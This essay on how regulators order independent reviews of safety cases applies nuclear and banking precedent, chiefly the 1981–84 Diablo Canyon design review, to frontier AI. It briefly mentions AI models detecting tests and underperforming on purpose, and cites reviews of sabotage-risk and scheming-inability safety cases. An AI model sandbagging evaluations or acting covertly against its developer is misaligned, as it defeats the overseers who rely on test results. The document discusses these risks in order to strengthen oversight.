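# Independent third-party review of safety cases as a remedy imposed by regulators

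## Safety cases and independent reviews ordered by a regulator

An ordered review is an independent review that a regulator requires of a company after finding deficiencies in the company's own work. An outside person or firm, the reviewer, checks the work, and the company normally pays. The order stays in force until the regulator accepts that the company has corrected the deficiencies. In November 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspended the license to load fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California and required a set of design checks before it would restore the license, according to its letter to the plant's owner, *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981).

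Bank supervisors often use outside reviewers. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told the Senate that the agency had required banks to hire independent consultants in about 190 of 600 formal enforcement actions from 2008 through 2012 (*Testimony of Daniel P. Stipano*, 2013). Many of those consultants provided expertise that small banks lacked, so the figure overstates how often the OCC wanted a check on a bank it no longer trusted.

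For a company that builds advanced AI, the natural object of such a review is its safety case.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before that, safety assurance mostly meant following design rules. After a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). With a safety case, the company must show that its system is safe, and the reader presumes the system unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

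A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For example, a developer might want to show that its model would be of no real use to a cyberattacker, which is the kind of claim that *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through.

- The claim is that the model lacks the ability. The developer splits this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test, for instance that the model cannot break into a well-defended network.
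- The evidence is a set of test results: the model attempted a series of hacking exercises and failed them.
- The argument explains why failing the exercises means that the model would be no help in a real attack. The exercises have to resemble real attacks, and the testers have to have tried hard to draw the ability out.

The argument is the part of a safety case that is easiest to leave out and most open to attack. Feakins and colleagues complain that at one point the template itself attaches evidence directly to a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of inference a defeater. Here one defeater would be that the model detected that the exercises were tests and performed below its ability.

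A safety case also includes limits. In an illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The case allows for a stated amount of later improvement in the model, and once the model improves beyond that, the developer must write a new safety case.

A safety claim can be true even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, which argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small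 sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other grounds, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. Similarly, a regulator who finds a safety case faulty has learned that the company has not shown its system to be safe, but not that the system is dangerous.

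Experts disagree about how much protection safety cases give, and much depends on who checks them. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise to rubber-stamp the product. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### Four kinds of checking

The first check comes from the company's own staff, who know the system best but also have the most reason to want a favorable answer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside critique of a safety case from Google's AI laboratory, identifies confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as the weaknesses of safety cases that developers write themselves.

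A company can also invite an outside review. Anthropic did so for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the risk that the same model might act covertly against its developer's interests. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. After METR sent a draft of its criticisms, Anthropic revised the report, and METR withdrew two objections it had classed as significant. But the two organizations worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic did not block the review, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. Still, the company decides whether an invited review happens at all, and in this case it could also decide whether the public would read the result.

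A routine audit removes the first of those decisions, because it happens on schedule whether or not anyone suspects a problem. An Illinois law requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York have comparable laws but require no such audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

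An ordered review begins with a problem that the regulator has already found, though the line between it and other kinds of review is not always sharp. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a report on a firm by an outside expert, called a "skilled person" in British law. *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons*, the section of the FCA's handbook on this power, lists four uses: diagnosing risks, monitoring them, preventing harm and remedying it. A purely diagnostic report may come before any finding against the firm, in which case it is closer to an audit than to a remedy.

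### What changes once the company's work has failed

An auditor with no grounds for suspicion can take a good deal on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades AI audits by how much the auditor has to trust the company. At the lower levels the auditor relies on information from the company, and at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception. When a regulator orders a review, the reviewer has less reason to trust the company, because it made an error that its own checks missed or let through, and everything else it has submitted relied on the same checks. The reviewer therefore has to find out what else the failure affected, in addition to seeing that the known error is corrected.

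The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), a procedure for nuclear plants whose performance has slipped, distinguishes "extent of condition" from "extent of cause." Extent of condition refers to whether the same fault exists elsewhere, such as whether other valves are in the same state as one that failed. Extent of cause refers to whether the fault's root cause may have produced other faults, including ones that look quite different. In the NRC's example, a plant's staff had misaligned a safety injection system. Its fire protection team realized that fire suppression equipment was tagged and aligned by the same method, so the same cause could affect that equipment too.

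Suppose an AI developer's grading script counts crashed test runs as failures by the model, which makes the model look less capable than it is. Repairing the script and rerunning the test corrects one result. The extent of condition is the set of other tests that used the script. If the root cause is that nobody outside the testing team checks grading code, the extent of cause includes every test the team has run, even those that used different scripts.

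Companies often stop looking for a root cause too early. The NRC requires a root cause to meet four conditions: the problem would not have occurred without it, removing it keeps the problem from recurring, removing it also prevents similar problems, and the company can realistically remove it. Inspectors watch for common mistakes, such as renaming the effect and calling it a cause, or citing a rule violation as its own cause.

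For milder lapses, NRC inspectors challenge the company's analysis but need not repeat it. For more serious lapses, they follow the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021) and independently assess how far the fault and its cause extend.

### The usual sequence

Orders differ between industries, but most follow roughly the same steps. Most of the detail below comes from the fullest official description, the OCC's *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (2013).

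1. Trigger. The regulator finds a serious deficiency and decides whether an outside review is the right response. The OCC weighs, among other things, how severe the violation is and whether it has confidence in management to find and fix the problem.
2. Order. The regulator sets out what the company must have reviewed. It may add a hold point, a stage that the company may not pass until the regulator accepts stated results. At a nuclear plant this can be the loading of fuel.
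3. Choice of reviewer. The bank proposes a consultant and the OCC must state in writing that it does not object. The OCC applies independence criteria, which are tests of the reviewer's ties to the company: all work for the bank over at least three years, fees as a share of the consultant's revenue, personal relationships with directors or executives, and staff who used to work at the bank. It disqualifies a consultant that has already assessed the transactions or policies in question.
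4. Approved plan. The OCC examines the contract and the work plan, and later changes of substance need its written approval. Where the reviewer will check only a sample, the plan should also say what results will force a larger one, as the NRC required in 1981.
5. Access. The reviewer needs the company's records and staff, and the regulator needs to see the reviewer's work. The OCC can demand drafts and working papers and can meet the consultant in private. Some regulators add a communication protocol, written rules on how reviewer and company may exchange information, drafts and findings.
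6. Findings. The reviewer reports to the bank's board, and the OCC reads the report and can send either party back to do more. A finding is a deficiency that the reviewer has confirmed; a concern still under examination is an open item.
7. Corrective action. The bank writes a plan to fix each finding and its root cause. The board approves the plan, and the OCC must clear it before the bank carries it out.
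8. Re-checking. The regulator verifies that the fixes exist and that they address the causes. NRC inspectors examine completed fixes at once and set a date to return for those still on paper.
9. Lifting of the order. A finished report does not end the matter. The OCC keeps its enforcement action in place until the bank complies with every article of it.

### Why regulators use outsiders, and who pays them

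A regulator could send its own inspectors to do all of this. Stipano told the Senate that the OCC often prefers consultants because they know the subject, have often seen similar failures elsewhere, supply enough people to finish on time, and had no part in the activity under review. The FCA likewise considers whether it has the expertise and the staff, and whether it can rely on the firm to produce an objective report.

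The firm concerned pays for a skilled person's review, whereas the FCA recovers the cost of investigations by its own staff through its general fee scheme. According to the FCA, the 19 skilled person reviews that finished in the 2025/26 financial year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each.

Advocates of AI auditing also cite the shortage of public expertise. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public need not depend entirely on governments for technical skill and capacity. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI systems and could expect some of the business, but the NRC and the OCC, which have far longer histories and regulate settled subjects, also turned to outsiders. The regulator still makes the decision, and the OCC insists that a consultant does not replace its own judgment.

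In many reviews ordered by a regulator, the company under suspicion selects and pays the reviewer, which is an obvious weakness. Of the 31 skilled person reviews that the FCA commissioned in 2025/26, the regulated firm appointed the reviewer in 26 and the FCA in five. In the following quarter, firms appointed the reviewer in all eight, subject to the FCA's approval, as its page *Skilled person reviews* shows. Only 11 reviewing firms carried out the 31 reviews in 2025/26. In so small a market, a reviewer known for being strict could lose its next engagement to a more lenient competitor. That risk can affect how hard even an honest reviewer presses a question, or whether it reports a concern as a finding.

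A regulator can choose the reviewer and still make the firm pay, as the FCA did in its five direct appointments. Illinois bans tying an auditor's payment to results, which removes the crudest incentive to report favorably, but the developer still hires the auditor.

The regulator can also have little power over the reviewer, because its legal authority is over the company. Stipano complained that the OCC could act directly against a consultant only if it proved knowing or reckless misconduct that caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm to the bank. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the OCC had no jurisdiction over the accounting firm Grant Thornton, although a bank had hired the firm under the bank's agreement with the OCC.

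The safeguards in the OCC's sequence weigh against all this, especially its veto over the choice of consultant and its right to see the drafts. The agency adopted that guidance after ordering a review of mortgage foreclosures in 2011 that, Stipano conceded, had not served its objectives. Ordered reviews since 1981 have differed in how the company or regulator chose the reviewer, who paid, what the reviewer could see, how the reviewer dealt with the company, and what the company had to fix before the order ended. The question for the historical cases is which of these differences made a review credible and which left it worthless.

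## The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant: an ordered design review, 1981–1984

The utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) designed the two reactors of its Diablo Canyon plant, on the California coast, as mirror images. On September 22, 1981, the NRC licensed PG&E to load fuel into Unit 1 and run tests at up to 5% of full power. Six days later, PG&E reported that engineers had used a drawing of Unit 2 in the earthquake analysis of Unit 1, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983).

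The mistake concerned the annulus, a ring of steelwork inside the containment building that supports pipes and equipment. Engineers calculate how strongly each part of such a structure would shake in an earthquake, then check that whatever is attached there could withstand it. Because the drawing was reversed, they had assigned the shaking to the wrong places. PG&E had not yet loaded fuel and agreed to delay doing so.

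PG&E and its consultants soon found more errors. Designers had used outdated shaking estimates for cable supports, and the weights assumed for the annulus differed from those of the structure as built. In October NRC inspectors visited PG&E and URS/Blume, its main seismic consultant. They learned that PG&E had not imposed the federal quality assurance rules on its safety-related service contractors until late 1977 or early 1978, and that it had handled much of the Blume work informally. A company that had sent one contractor the wrong drawing could have sent others wrong information too, so correcting the annulus would have done little to show that the rest of the design was sound.

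### What the order and the letter required

On November 19, 1981, the NRC's commissioners suspended the license in order CLI-81-30, and the agency's staff sent PG&E a letter with further demands. Each document listed the work required before a different step that PG&E wanted to take.

- Before it could load fuel, PG&E needed an independent check of the seismic work that outside contractors had done under service contracts before June 1978. This became Phase I.
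- Before the NRC would consider operation above 5% of full power, PG&E needed similar checks of the contractors' non-seismic work from the same period, of its own internal design work, and of all service contracts after January 1978. This became Phase II.

For both phases, PG&E had to submit the reviewers' qualifications and a program plan for approval, then file a progress report every two weeks. At the end it had to report the basic cause and significance of the errors and provide a schedule for any changes to the plant. The Governor of California and the joint intervenors, a coalition opposing the plant in the licensing case, could comment on the plans and the choice of reviewers.

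### The drafts that the regulator had not seen

By then PG&E already had a reviewer. In late September it had asked R. L. Cloud Associates, an engineering firm in Berkeley, to look for further seismic errors. The contract was oral until PG&E put it in writing on December 1. The NRC came to rely on the review, though no one had settled the terms.

The NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982) shows the confusion in its account of two meetings that fall. On October 9 a lawyer for the plant's opponents asked for an independent audit. Harold Denton, head of the NRC's reactor licensing office, replied that he assumed Cloud's work was one. On November 3 the NRC asked when it could expect Cloud's report, and PG&E's outside lawyer, Bruce Norton, answered that the company did not have it either. Denton then asked how PG&E would handle comments on the draft and preserve the reviewer's independence. Norton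 said he resented the implication and offered to let the NRC see the report first.

Cloud Associates had already sent PG&E a draft on October 21 and a revised one on October 26, and it sent a third on November 6. PG&E's engineers commented on all three, and the NRC received the fourth version on November 18.

Six PG&E employees at the November 3 meeting knew about the drafts, as did Robert Cloud. Two of the six recognized that the lawyer's statements were misleading, but neither corrected them. One said he had been a peripheral participant and had assumed someone else would speak up. Norton did not know about the drafts. He had asked beforehand whether the report was finished, and someone had told him it would be ready in a week or two.

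The NRC heard about the drafts from Congress. Representative Morris Udall told the agency in late November that an earlier version existed, and Representative Leon Panetta told it on December 10 that PG&E had commented on that version. In a closed meeting recorded in the NRC's *Discussion of Region V Report on Diablo Canyon* (1982), officials told the commissioners that PG&E had handed over the first draft when the agency asked for it but had not mentioned that there were others.

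The NRC's regional office opened an investigation on December 16 and took sworn testimony from 25 people, 19 from PG&E and six who were current or former employees of Cloud Associates. PG&E's witnesses said they had reviewed the drafts for accuracy and completeness. The NRC concluded that some of the editorial changes in the handwritten comments, if accepted, would have made the drafts less critical of PG&E.

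One engineer testified that he had wanted to remove inaccurate comments, and that whether they were also adverse was incidental. Another cited a paragraph of the draft that looked damaging when read alone, because it said PG&E had apparently given no design information to the suppliers of equipment for the plant's water intake. According to the next page, PG&E had qualified the only relevant pump itself, so it had nothing to send. The complaint is fair and shows why companies want to see drafts, but a reader of the final report could not have told a correction like this one from an attempt to soften a criticism.

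PG&E's vice president for engineering said he had told his chief engineers not to edit or "wordsmith" the drafts. The investigators could not establish whether the instruction reached the people who wrote the comments. The five Cloud employees who worked on the drafts all testified that nobody had pressed them to accept changes.

No one had broken a rule, either. Both firms had routinely shared drafts with clients for years. The NRC found that neither it nor PG&E had given Cloud Associates any real guidance on how to handle its results. The NRC had also never taken up Norton's offer to send the reports however the agency preferred.

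Every witness worked, or had worked, for one of the two firms involved, so testimony about motives could not settle whether the comments had changed the findings. In the second phase, investigators examined the documents. The NRC required PG&E and Cloud Associates to list, under oath, every written comment and every oral comment they knew of. For each comment, they had to give the author, any revision that followed, the reason for the revision and the supporting papers.

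Regional officials reported the outcome to the commissioners on February 5, 1982, at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Discussion of Phase I of the Diablo Canyon Report* (1982). They said the revisions appeared justified, with two exceptions that they called "not too significant." In those two cases, they thought Cloud Associates had not searched the records enough to support everything it wrote, but had not been trying to make PG&E look better.

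The commissioners then argued about how to treat the statements of November 3. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, did not object to the sharing of drafts, because the NRC had provided no guidance against it, but he objected to the false statement, which he thought could have influenced the agency's staff whether or not anyone intended it to. Commissioner John Ahearne opposed a penalty because he saw no deliberate lie and the second phase had uncovered no drastic rewriting. Five days later the commissioners directed the staff to issue a notice of violation for a material false statement.

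As far as the NRC could tell, PG&E's comments had done little harm to the findings, but the agency needed an investigation under oath to learn even that. If Cloud Associates had recorded each comment and its response from the start, the agency could have read that record instead.

### Six criteria, and a chairman's letter

The NRC was meanwhile deciding who could carry out the ordered review. PG&E proposed Cloud Associates, along with Teledyne Engineering Services, a larger engineering firm. In a memorandum of December 21, 1981, Skjei (1981), in *Diablo Canyon Unit 1, Seismic Verification*, an NRC branch chief, assessed both against a set of draft criteria. He counted six and spelled out five (a later list, for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, has eight entries):

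1. whether the firm or its people had any previous involvement in the activities they would now review;
2. whether PG&E had previously hired them for any seismic design work;
3. whether PG&E had previously employed anyone involved;
4. whether anyone involved owned or controlled a significant amount of PG&E stock;
5. whether anyone involved had relatives in management at PG&E.

Both firms failed the second test. Cloud Associates had worked for PG&E on pipe restraints in 1979, and in October of that year had begun a major study of how plant systems would interact in an earthquake. Teledyne had done a $1.2 million project on pipe supports and other consulting work.

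Skjei also noticed ties among the reviewers. Robert Cloud and William Cooper, who later became a leading figure in Teledyne's review, had both worked at Teledyne from 1969 to 1971. Both had also served on an engineering code committee then chaired by Roger Reedy, whose firm was Cloud's subcontractor. Such ties are hard to avoid in a narrow specialty, but they matter if one of these people is supposed to check another's work.

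None of the five criteria covered how much a reviewer depended on the fee. On February 23, 1982, Cloud Associates told the NRC that the project had grown to make up about 60–70% of the firm's recent billings. Under the OCC's later criteria for bank consultants, that figure alone would have raised a serious question about the firm's independence.

Palladino set out the NRC's criteria for choosing reviewers in a letter to two congressmen dated February 1, 1982, which the agency later quoted as the basis for its decisions. The most important criterion was competence, based on knowledge and experience of the matters under review. Reviewers should also be independent, meaning able to give an objective technical judgment on the merits alone. They must not have worked on the particular activities they would review, and they needed a reputation for integrity.

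This test was looser than the one both firms had failed. Past seismic work for PG&E now disqualified a firm only if it was the work under review. The change had a practical reason, since an independent reviewer without experience of nuclear seismic design could still miss the errors. But it also allowed a firm to judge PG&E after earning money from the company, and such a firm might hope to earn more.

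The plant's opponents objected to Teledyne in late February, but in March the NRC commissioners accepted the Phase I plan and the staff approved Teledyne to lead the review. Cloud Associates stayed on for the seismic work but now reported to Teledyne, which reviewed and approved its work. Reedy's firm audited quality assurance. Stone & Webster, a large engineering company, later joined for the non-seismic systems. The NRC doubted that the team knew enough about civil structures, so Teledyne brought in two professors.

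The Independent Design Verification Program (IDVP), as the review was officially called, did not depend on any one firm being free of ties to PG&E. Teledyne Engineering Services' *IDVP Final Report* (1983) describes how at least one other firm checked each firm's technical work. This gave some protection against one reviewer's bias but less against a way of thinking that all the firms shared, and PG&E was still paying for the review.

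### Rules for dealing with the company

The reviewers could not avoid contact with PG&E, because they needed calculations that only the company or its contractors held and had to walk through the plant to compare it with the drawings. Teledyne's rules, which the NRC made it revise, therefore allowed frequent contact but required a record of it.

Each reviewer signed a statement of possible conflicts of interest. At the NRC's request, Teledyne extended the statements to supervisors and managers. It also expanded them to cover ties with Bechtel, the engineering company PG&E brought in during March 1982 to help run the project.

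The NRC checked these statements itself. Between November 1981 and January 1983, its inspectors examined conflict statements and résumés, interviewed reviewers in confidence, and asked them what their managers had told them about identifying and reporting concerns. The inspections covered more than three quarters of the people employed. The NRC reported no management pressure on anyone's judgment. A few reviewers had worked for Bechtel. Three of them, all at Reedy's firm, had worked for Bechtel more recently or for longer than the others. The agency interviewed those three again and accepted them after it found no continuing financial interest.

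A second procedure covered communication:

- Both sides had to document any interaction in their files.
- If a reviewer passed substantive information or conclusions to PG&E by telephone, a summary of the call went into the reviewers' files.
- If a meeting would cover substantive information or conclusions, the NRC, the state and the plant's opponents received notice and could attend.

The NRC's own meetings with the company and the reviewers were open to the public, and the agency published verbatim transcripts.

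PG&E could still dispute criticism, but now it did so on the record. In April 1982, after Reedy's firm had criticized its quality assurance, PG&E filed a formal response, *Comments on the R. F. Reedy, Inc., Quality Assurance Audit Report*. In it, the company argued that Reedy had judged work from before June 1978 by a 1982 reading of the rules, and it offered corrections and some different conclusions. The previous fall, PG&E had sent similar comments to Cloud in private. In their final position, the reviewers still criticized PG&E and some contractors for having at times done design work without a formal quality assurance program.

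The rules had gaps. NRC staff attended most of the meetings and sometimes saw PG&E's team argue its view in a way that could be taken as an attempt to influence the reviewers. On June 14, 1983, PG&E's team and the reviewers met without NRC staff, and a lawyer for the plant's opponents complained. The NRC conceded that PG&E's team might have presented its view improperly but concluded that the reviewers had not been swayed. For that meeting, the NRC relied on explanations from the reviewers and PG&E, which are weaker evidence than its own observations of other meetings.

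In October 1982, NRC staff spent two days at Cloud's offices examining how the reviewers worked, according to the agency's *Staff Report Evaluation* of one of the reviewers' reports. The NRC also commissioned its own seismic analyses from Brookhaven National Laboratory and used them as benchmarks for both PG&E's and the reviewers' results.

Teledyne thought the rules had worked, but found them difficult and unlike those of any other design review it knew. The reviewers at Diablo Canyon had to publish each concern as soon as they raised it, whereas in other reviews the reviewer and the utility could resolve a possible problem privately and make it public only once the reviewer had confirmed it. Teledyne also complained that the outside parties had almost never used their right to comment directly to the reviewers. But those parties often wrote to the NRC and attended many of the meetings,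 so the openness may still have been useful.

### From open item to repair

For a sample of structures and systems, the reviewers checked every aspect of the design work: drawings, specifications, criteria and calculations. They compared their own calculations with PG&E's and questioned differences of more than 15%. When they found a problem that could occur elsewhere, they looked for it in other parts of the plant.

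Each concern went into a numbered file as an open item. PG&E received the concern and could supply information, and the reviewers could visit the plant. They then either closed the file as a misunderstanding or placed the problem in a category:

- Class A: the equipment exceeded its design criteria or operating limits, and PG&E had to alter it or change how the plant operated.
- Class B: the equipment appeared to exceed those limits, but more realistic calculations or new tests could resolve the problem.
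- Class C: someone had engineered or installed safety equipment incorrectly, but it remained within its limits and needed no physical change.
- Class D: the error did not affect safety equipment. The reviewers never used this class.
- Deviation: someone had departed from standard procedure without making a mistake in the design or construction.

Teledyne used the word "finding" only for class A and B errors, and called the rest "observations." That is narrower than the usual sense, because a class C error was also a confirmed deficiency. By June 30, 1983, the reviewers had opened 321 files, which the NRC sorted as follows.

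| Outcome | Files |
|---|---|
| Findings (class A or B) | 25 |
| Combined with a related finding | 47 |
| Observations (class C errors and deviations) | 137 |
| Invalid, or not appropriate for a file | 108 |
| Not yet classified | 4 |

The table does not separate class C errors from deviations. Teledyne separated them for 271 of the files and counted 44 class C errors and 60 deviations, excluding those it had combined with findings. Many of the deviations were minor. In 22 files, the reviewers had started from drawings with drafting errors, then confirmed that the underlying analysis matched the plant.

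Teledyne was irritated that the press, the plant's opponents and sometimes NRC staff had called all 300-odd files errors, when most were not. But the number of findings understates the extent of the problems, because a finding could cover anything from a single valve to a whole building. The 25 findings included re-evaluations of the turbine building, the auxiliary building, the fuel handling building, the water intake structure and much of the plant's piping.

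Cloud Associates opened 212 of the 321 files, including 16 of the 25 findings. Its disputed preliminary report had produced 30 files, of which one became a finding and nine were merged into others. Most of the errors were in the seismic work, so Cloud had more to find than the other firms, but its record is still not that of a firm protecting its client.

The reviewers also asked whether small problems added up to a large one. They went back through the observations and found several patterns, such as bolts whose installed diameter differed from the one in the calculations. They checked the bolt discrepancy further and found more open items.

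The reviewers could not close a file that called for a repair until they had verified PG&E's solution. Workers added columns, beams and bracing to the annulus, stiffened the turbine building, strengthened or moved many pipe supports, and installed fire barriers between electrical circuits.

Teledyne issued its final report before the reviewers had finished re-checking. PG&E's project team had asked for the report by June 30, 1983, and kept to that date even though both its own work and the reviewers' had fallen behind. Teledyne met the deadline and marked the unfinished sections "To Be Supplemented." At that point the reviewers had verified the fire barriers but not the changes to the annulus or the turbine building, and only seven of the 25 findings were completely resolved. NRC staff still recommended restoring the license that August, on condition that they could confirm the remaining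 work needed for each stage.

### From a sample to a full re-verification

The NRC had ordered a check by sample, and the plan set out in advance what would happen if the sample found problems, which it did. In June 1982 the reviewers recommended additional verification and more samples in their first IDVP *Interim Technical Report*. Early that year, partly because of the first results, PG&E had already decided to re-verify the seismic design of every safety-related structure, system and component in Unit 1. It set up a joint organization with Bechtel to do this, led by a senior Bechtel manager who reported to a PG&E executive vice president.

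The reviewers' task then changed from pursuing each seismic problem in the original sample separately to checking samples of PG&E's new work. For example, PG&E had logged about 210 calculations for the restraints that hold a pipe in place if it breaks. The reviewers chose 12 restraints in a variety of systems and locations, including some close to the control room. These involved 25 of the calculations.

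Because the company had redone everything, it could catch seismic errors outside the reviewers' sample. But most of the plant had been rechecked only by the company, whose checks had failed the first time. The defense was that Bechtel had joined the work, and that the work followed a quality assurance program the NRC had approved in 1982.

The non-seismic review stayed small. The reviewers examined three systems in full: the backup water supply for the steam generators, the control room's ventilation, and the safety-related part of a 4,160-volt electrical system. Five problems seemed general enough to warrant checking other systems. The NRC judged that there were too few findings to warrant anything like the seismic program. The review also grew to include construction, because nobody knew whether the failures in design quality assurance had occurred there too. Stone & Webster audited two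 construction contractors and found the work satisfactory, apart from one case of poor documentation.

### Three hold points

By late 1982 the original division into two phases no longer made sense. Errors did not stop at the 1978 boundary, or at the line between seismic and non-seismic work. In December the commissioners replaced it with three decisions, as Palladino (1983), in *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns*, explained to Congress:

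1. loading fuel and testing the systems cold;
2. starting the nuclear reaction and testing at up to 5% of full power;
3. operating at full power.

At each hold point, PG&E had to have finished reviewing and repairing all the safety equipment needed for the next step. Before the NRC would allow even fuel loading, work on both phases also had to be far enough along to give confidence that no other significant error existed. Otherwise PG&E could have loaded fuel based on its checks of some systems while a serious flaw went unnoticed in others.

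In March 1983, the seismic phase was about two-thirds complete and the other phase one-third. The first decision was expected that month and the full-power decision in June, but the schedule soon slipped.

### Who was to blame, and was the sample good enough?

The order required an account of the basic cause, and PG&E and the reviewers gave different ones. PG&E denied that there was a single cause, but thought the most pervasive factor was that technology, criteria and requirements had evolved over the years. The reviewers named two causes: information had been lost as it passed between design groups, and the design records were too poor for later engineers to interpret reliably. They also noted that the design work had lasted 15 years and that the plant had gone through two complete seismic designs, the second in the late 1970s to allow for a larger earthquake on the nearby Hosgri fault.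 In their view, these background factors implied no criticism of anyone.

The NRC agreed with all of this but considered PG&E's management the more fundamental cause. When the Hosgri requirements arrived, managers failed to recognize that they needed a rigorous and well-controlled redesign. This is the most useful of the three accounts because a company has more control over how it manages a redesign than over how technology evolves. The reviewers had evidence for this explanation, but only the NRC stated it explicitly.

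Opponents of the plant also argued that the review's sample was neither complete nor statistically valid. The reviewers had used engineering judgment to choose what to examine, and a sample chosen that way cannot be used to calculate a limit on how many errors remain in the unexamined parts.

Teledyne conceded part of the point, writing that it had never intended to find every error, only those that affected whether the plant met the terms of its license application. It relied on the rules for expanding the sample and on PG&E's almost total review of the seismic design. The NRC's staff likewise considered the approach to satisfy the order, and concluded that there was reasonable assurance that no further significant design errors remained.

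The reply is convincing for the seismic design, where PG&E had gone over the whole design again and the reviewers were sampling that second effort. It is less convincing for the other systems, where confidence in many unexamined parts depended on three examined systems and the reviewers' sense of which problems might recur. The findings were also limited as evidence of danger, because the reviewers judged the plant against its license criteria and left PG&E to investigate whether a violation had created a substantial safety hazard.

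The dispute went to the NRC's licensing appeal board, which had reopened its hearing on design quality assurance. In March 1984, the board held in its decision ALAB-763 that the verification programs gave adequate confidence in the design of Unit 1, despite the lack of a statistical sample.

An NRC inspector named Yin had also raised concerns. A peer review group concluded that the issues were resolved, and the NRC's standing committee of outside safety advisers agreed after hearing from Yin. According to the NRC, the commissioners voted on August 2, 1984 to grant Unit 1 a full-power license and decided that Yin did not need to investigate further before the plant ran at full power.

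## Three more nuclear plants, 1982–1999: stricter rules for reviewers

While reviewers were still examining Diablo Canyon, the NRC lost confidence in how Consumers Power was building two reactors at Midland, Michigan, and a licensing board began to doubt the design of the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. In 1996 the agency ordered outside reviews at Millstone, a Connecticut plant that was already operating. The rules for reviewers grew stricter, but at Comanche Peak the stricter rules came after the reviewer had started work and led to a long dispute.

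### Midland: a review with no end date

In June 1982 the NRC's standing committee of outside safety advisers recommended a broader assessment of Midland that would cover the electrical, control and mechanical equipment as well as the piping and foundations. The NRC agreed the next month and asked Consumers Power to propose an independent review of the design.

NRC staff also testified that they could not see why Consumers Power was having such difficulty carrying out its quality assurance program, the procedures and inspections meant to ensure that workers build what the engineers designed. A design review could not solve this problem. The staff asked the company for a remedy, but its first proposals, in September 1982, lacked detail, particularly about the independent reviews.

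A fuller plan followed on October 5. It is in the NRC's files with a letter from the plant's site manager, Miller (1982), *Non-Q Materials for Underpinning*. Two of the plan's three parts offered less than they seemed to. One was an audit the company's program already required every two years. The other was a construction evaluation of a type the industry had already promised the NRC for most plants under construction, although Consumers Power would use an outside contractor where most utilities planned to use their own staff. Only the third part, a check of one safety system by the engineering firm TERA, was the design review the NRC had requested.

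For the first two parts, Consumers Power chose Management Analysis Company, which had audited the utility before and had helped with an improvement program at another of its plants. The utility defended the choice by pointing out that the firm had never done engineering or construction work for it. But the firm would still be judging a quality program it had already reported on.

The plan's independence criteria covered past work, employment, stock and family ties, much like those the NRC had drafted for Diablo Canyon. Because they applied only to individuals, a firm could earn fees from the company for years and still supply a team that met every criterion.

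The plan's rules on drafts were stricter than any in force at Diablo Canyon in the fall of 1981, when PG&E commented privately on Cloud's report. Consumers Power promised an auditable record of every comment on a draft or final report, every change that followed and the reason for it. TERA later went further, promising in a letter in the NRC's files to append comments on its report unedited and to identify all changes to the text.

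The NRC also took some control of the sample. Consumers Power had picked the backup water supply for the steam generators as the system TERA would check. In March 1983 the NRC added two more, the emergency power supply and the control room's ventilation, which made the list very similar to the one at Diablo Canyon. A company that chooses the sample can steer the reviewer toward its best work, even without meaning to. The agency accepted TERA for the original system in May but waited for the firm's expanded plan before approving the rest, according to the NRC's *Acceptance of TERA Corporation for Independent Design and Construction Verification Program*.

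None of this covered the remaining construction. In December 1982 Consumers Power started a completion program that it had designed and would manage itself. The NRC wanted an outside firm to watch over the program, and the company proposed Stone & Webster, which was also one of the reviewers at Diablo Canyon. The NRC approved the firm in a letter of September 29, 1983. A copy is attached to a filing by the Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE, 1984), which opposed the Comanche Peak plant and wanted the same standards there.

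The NRC took its definitions of competence and independence from Chairman Palladino's 1982 letter, but applied them in more detail:

- The firm had to be independent of both Consumers Power and the contractors whose work it would check. One person from Stone & Webster had earlier helped to plan the plant's move from construction to operation, and the NRC judged this too limited to disqualify the firm.
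- The professional staff assigned to the review gave the NRC sworn statements about their independence. According to Stone & Webster, none of them had worked at Midland or for Consumers Power before.
- For competence, the NRC looked at the firm's record in similar reviews and at the experience of its key people. It then checked their references or spoke to NRC staff who knew them.
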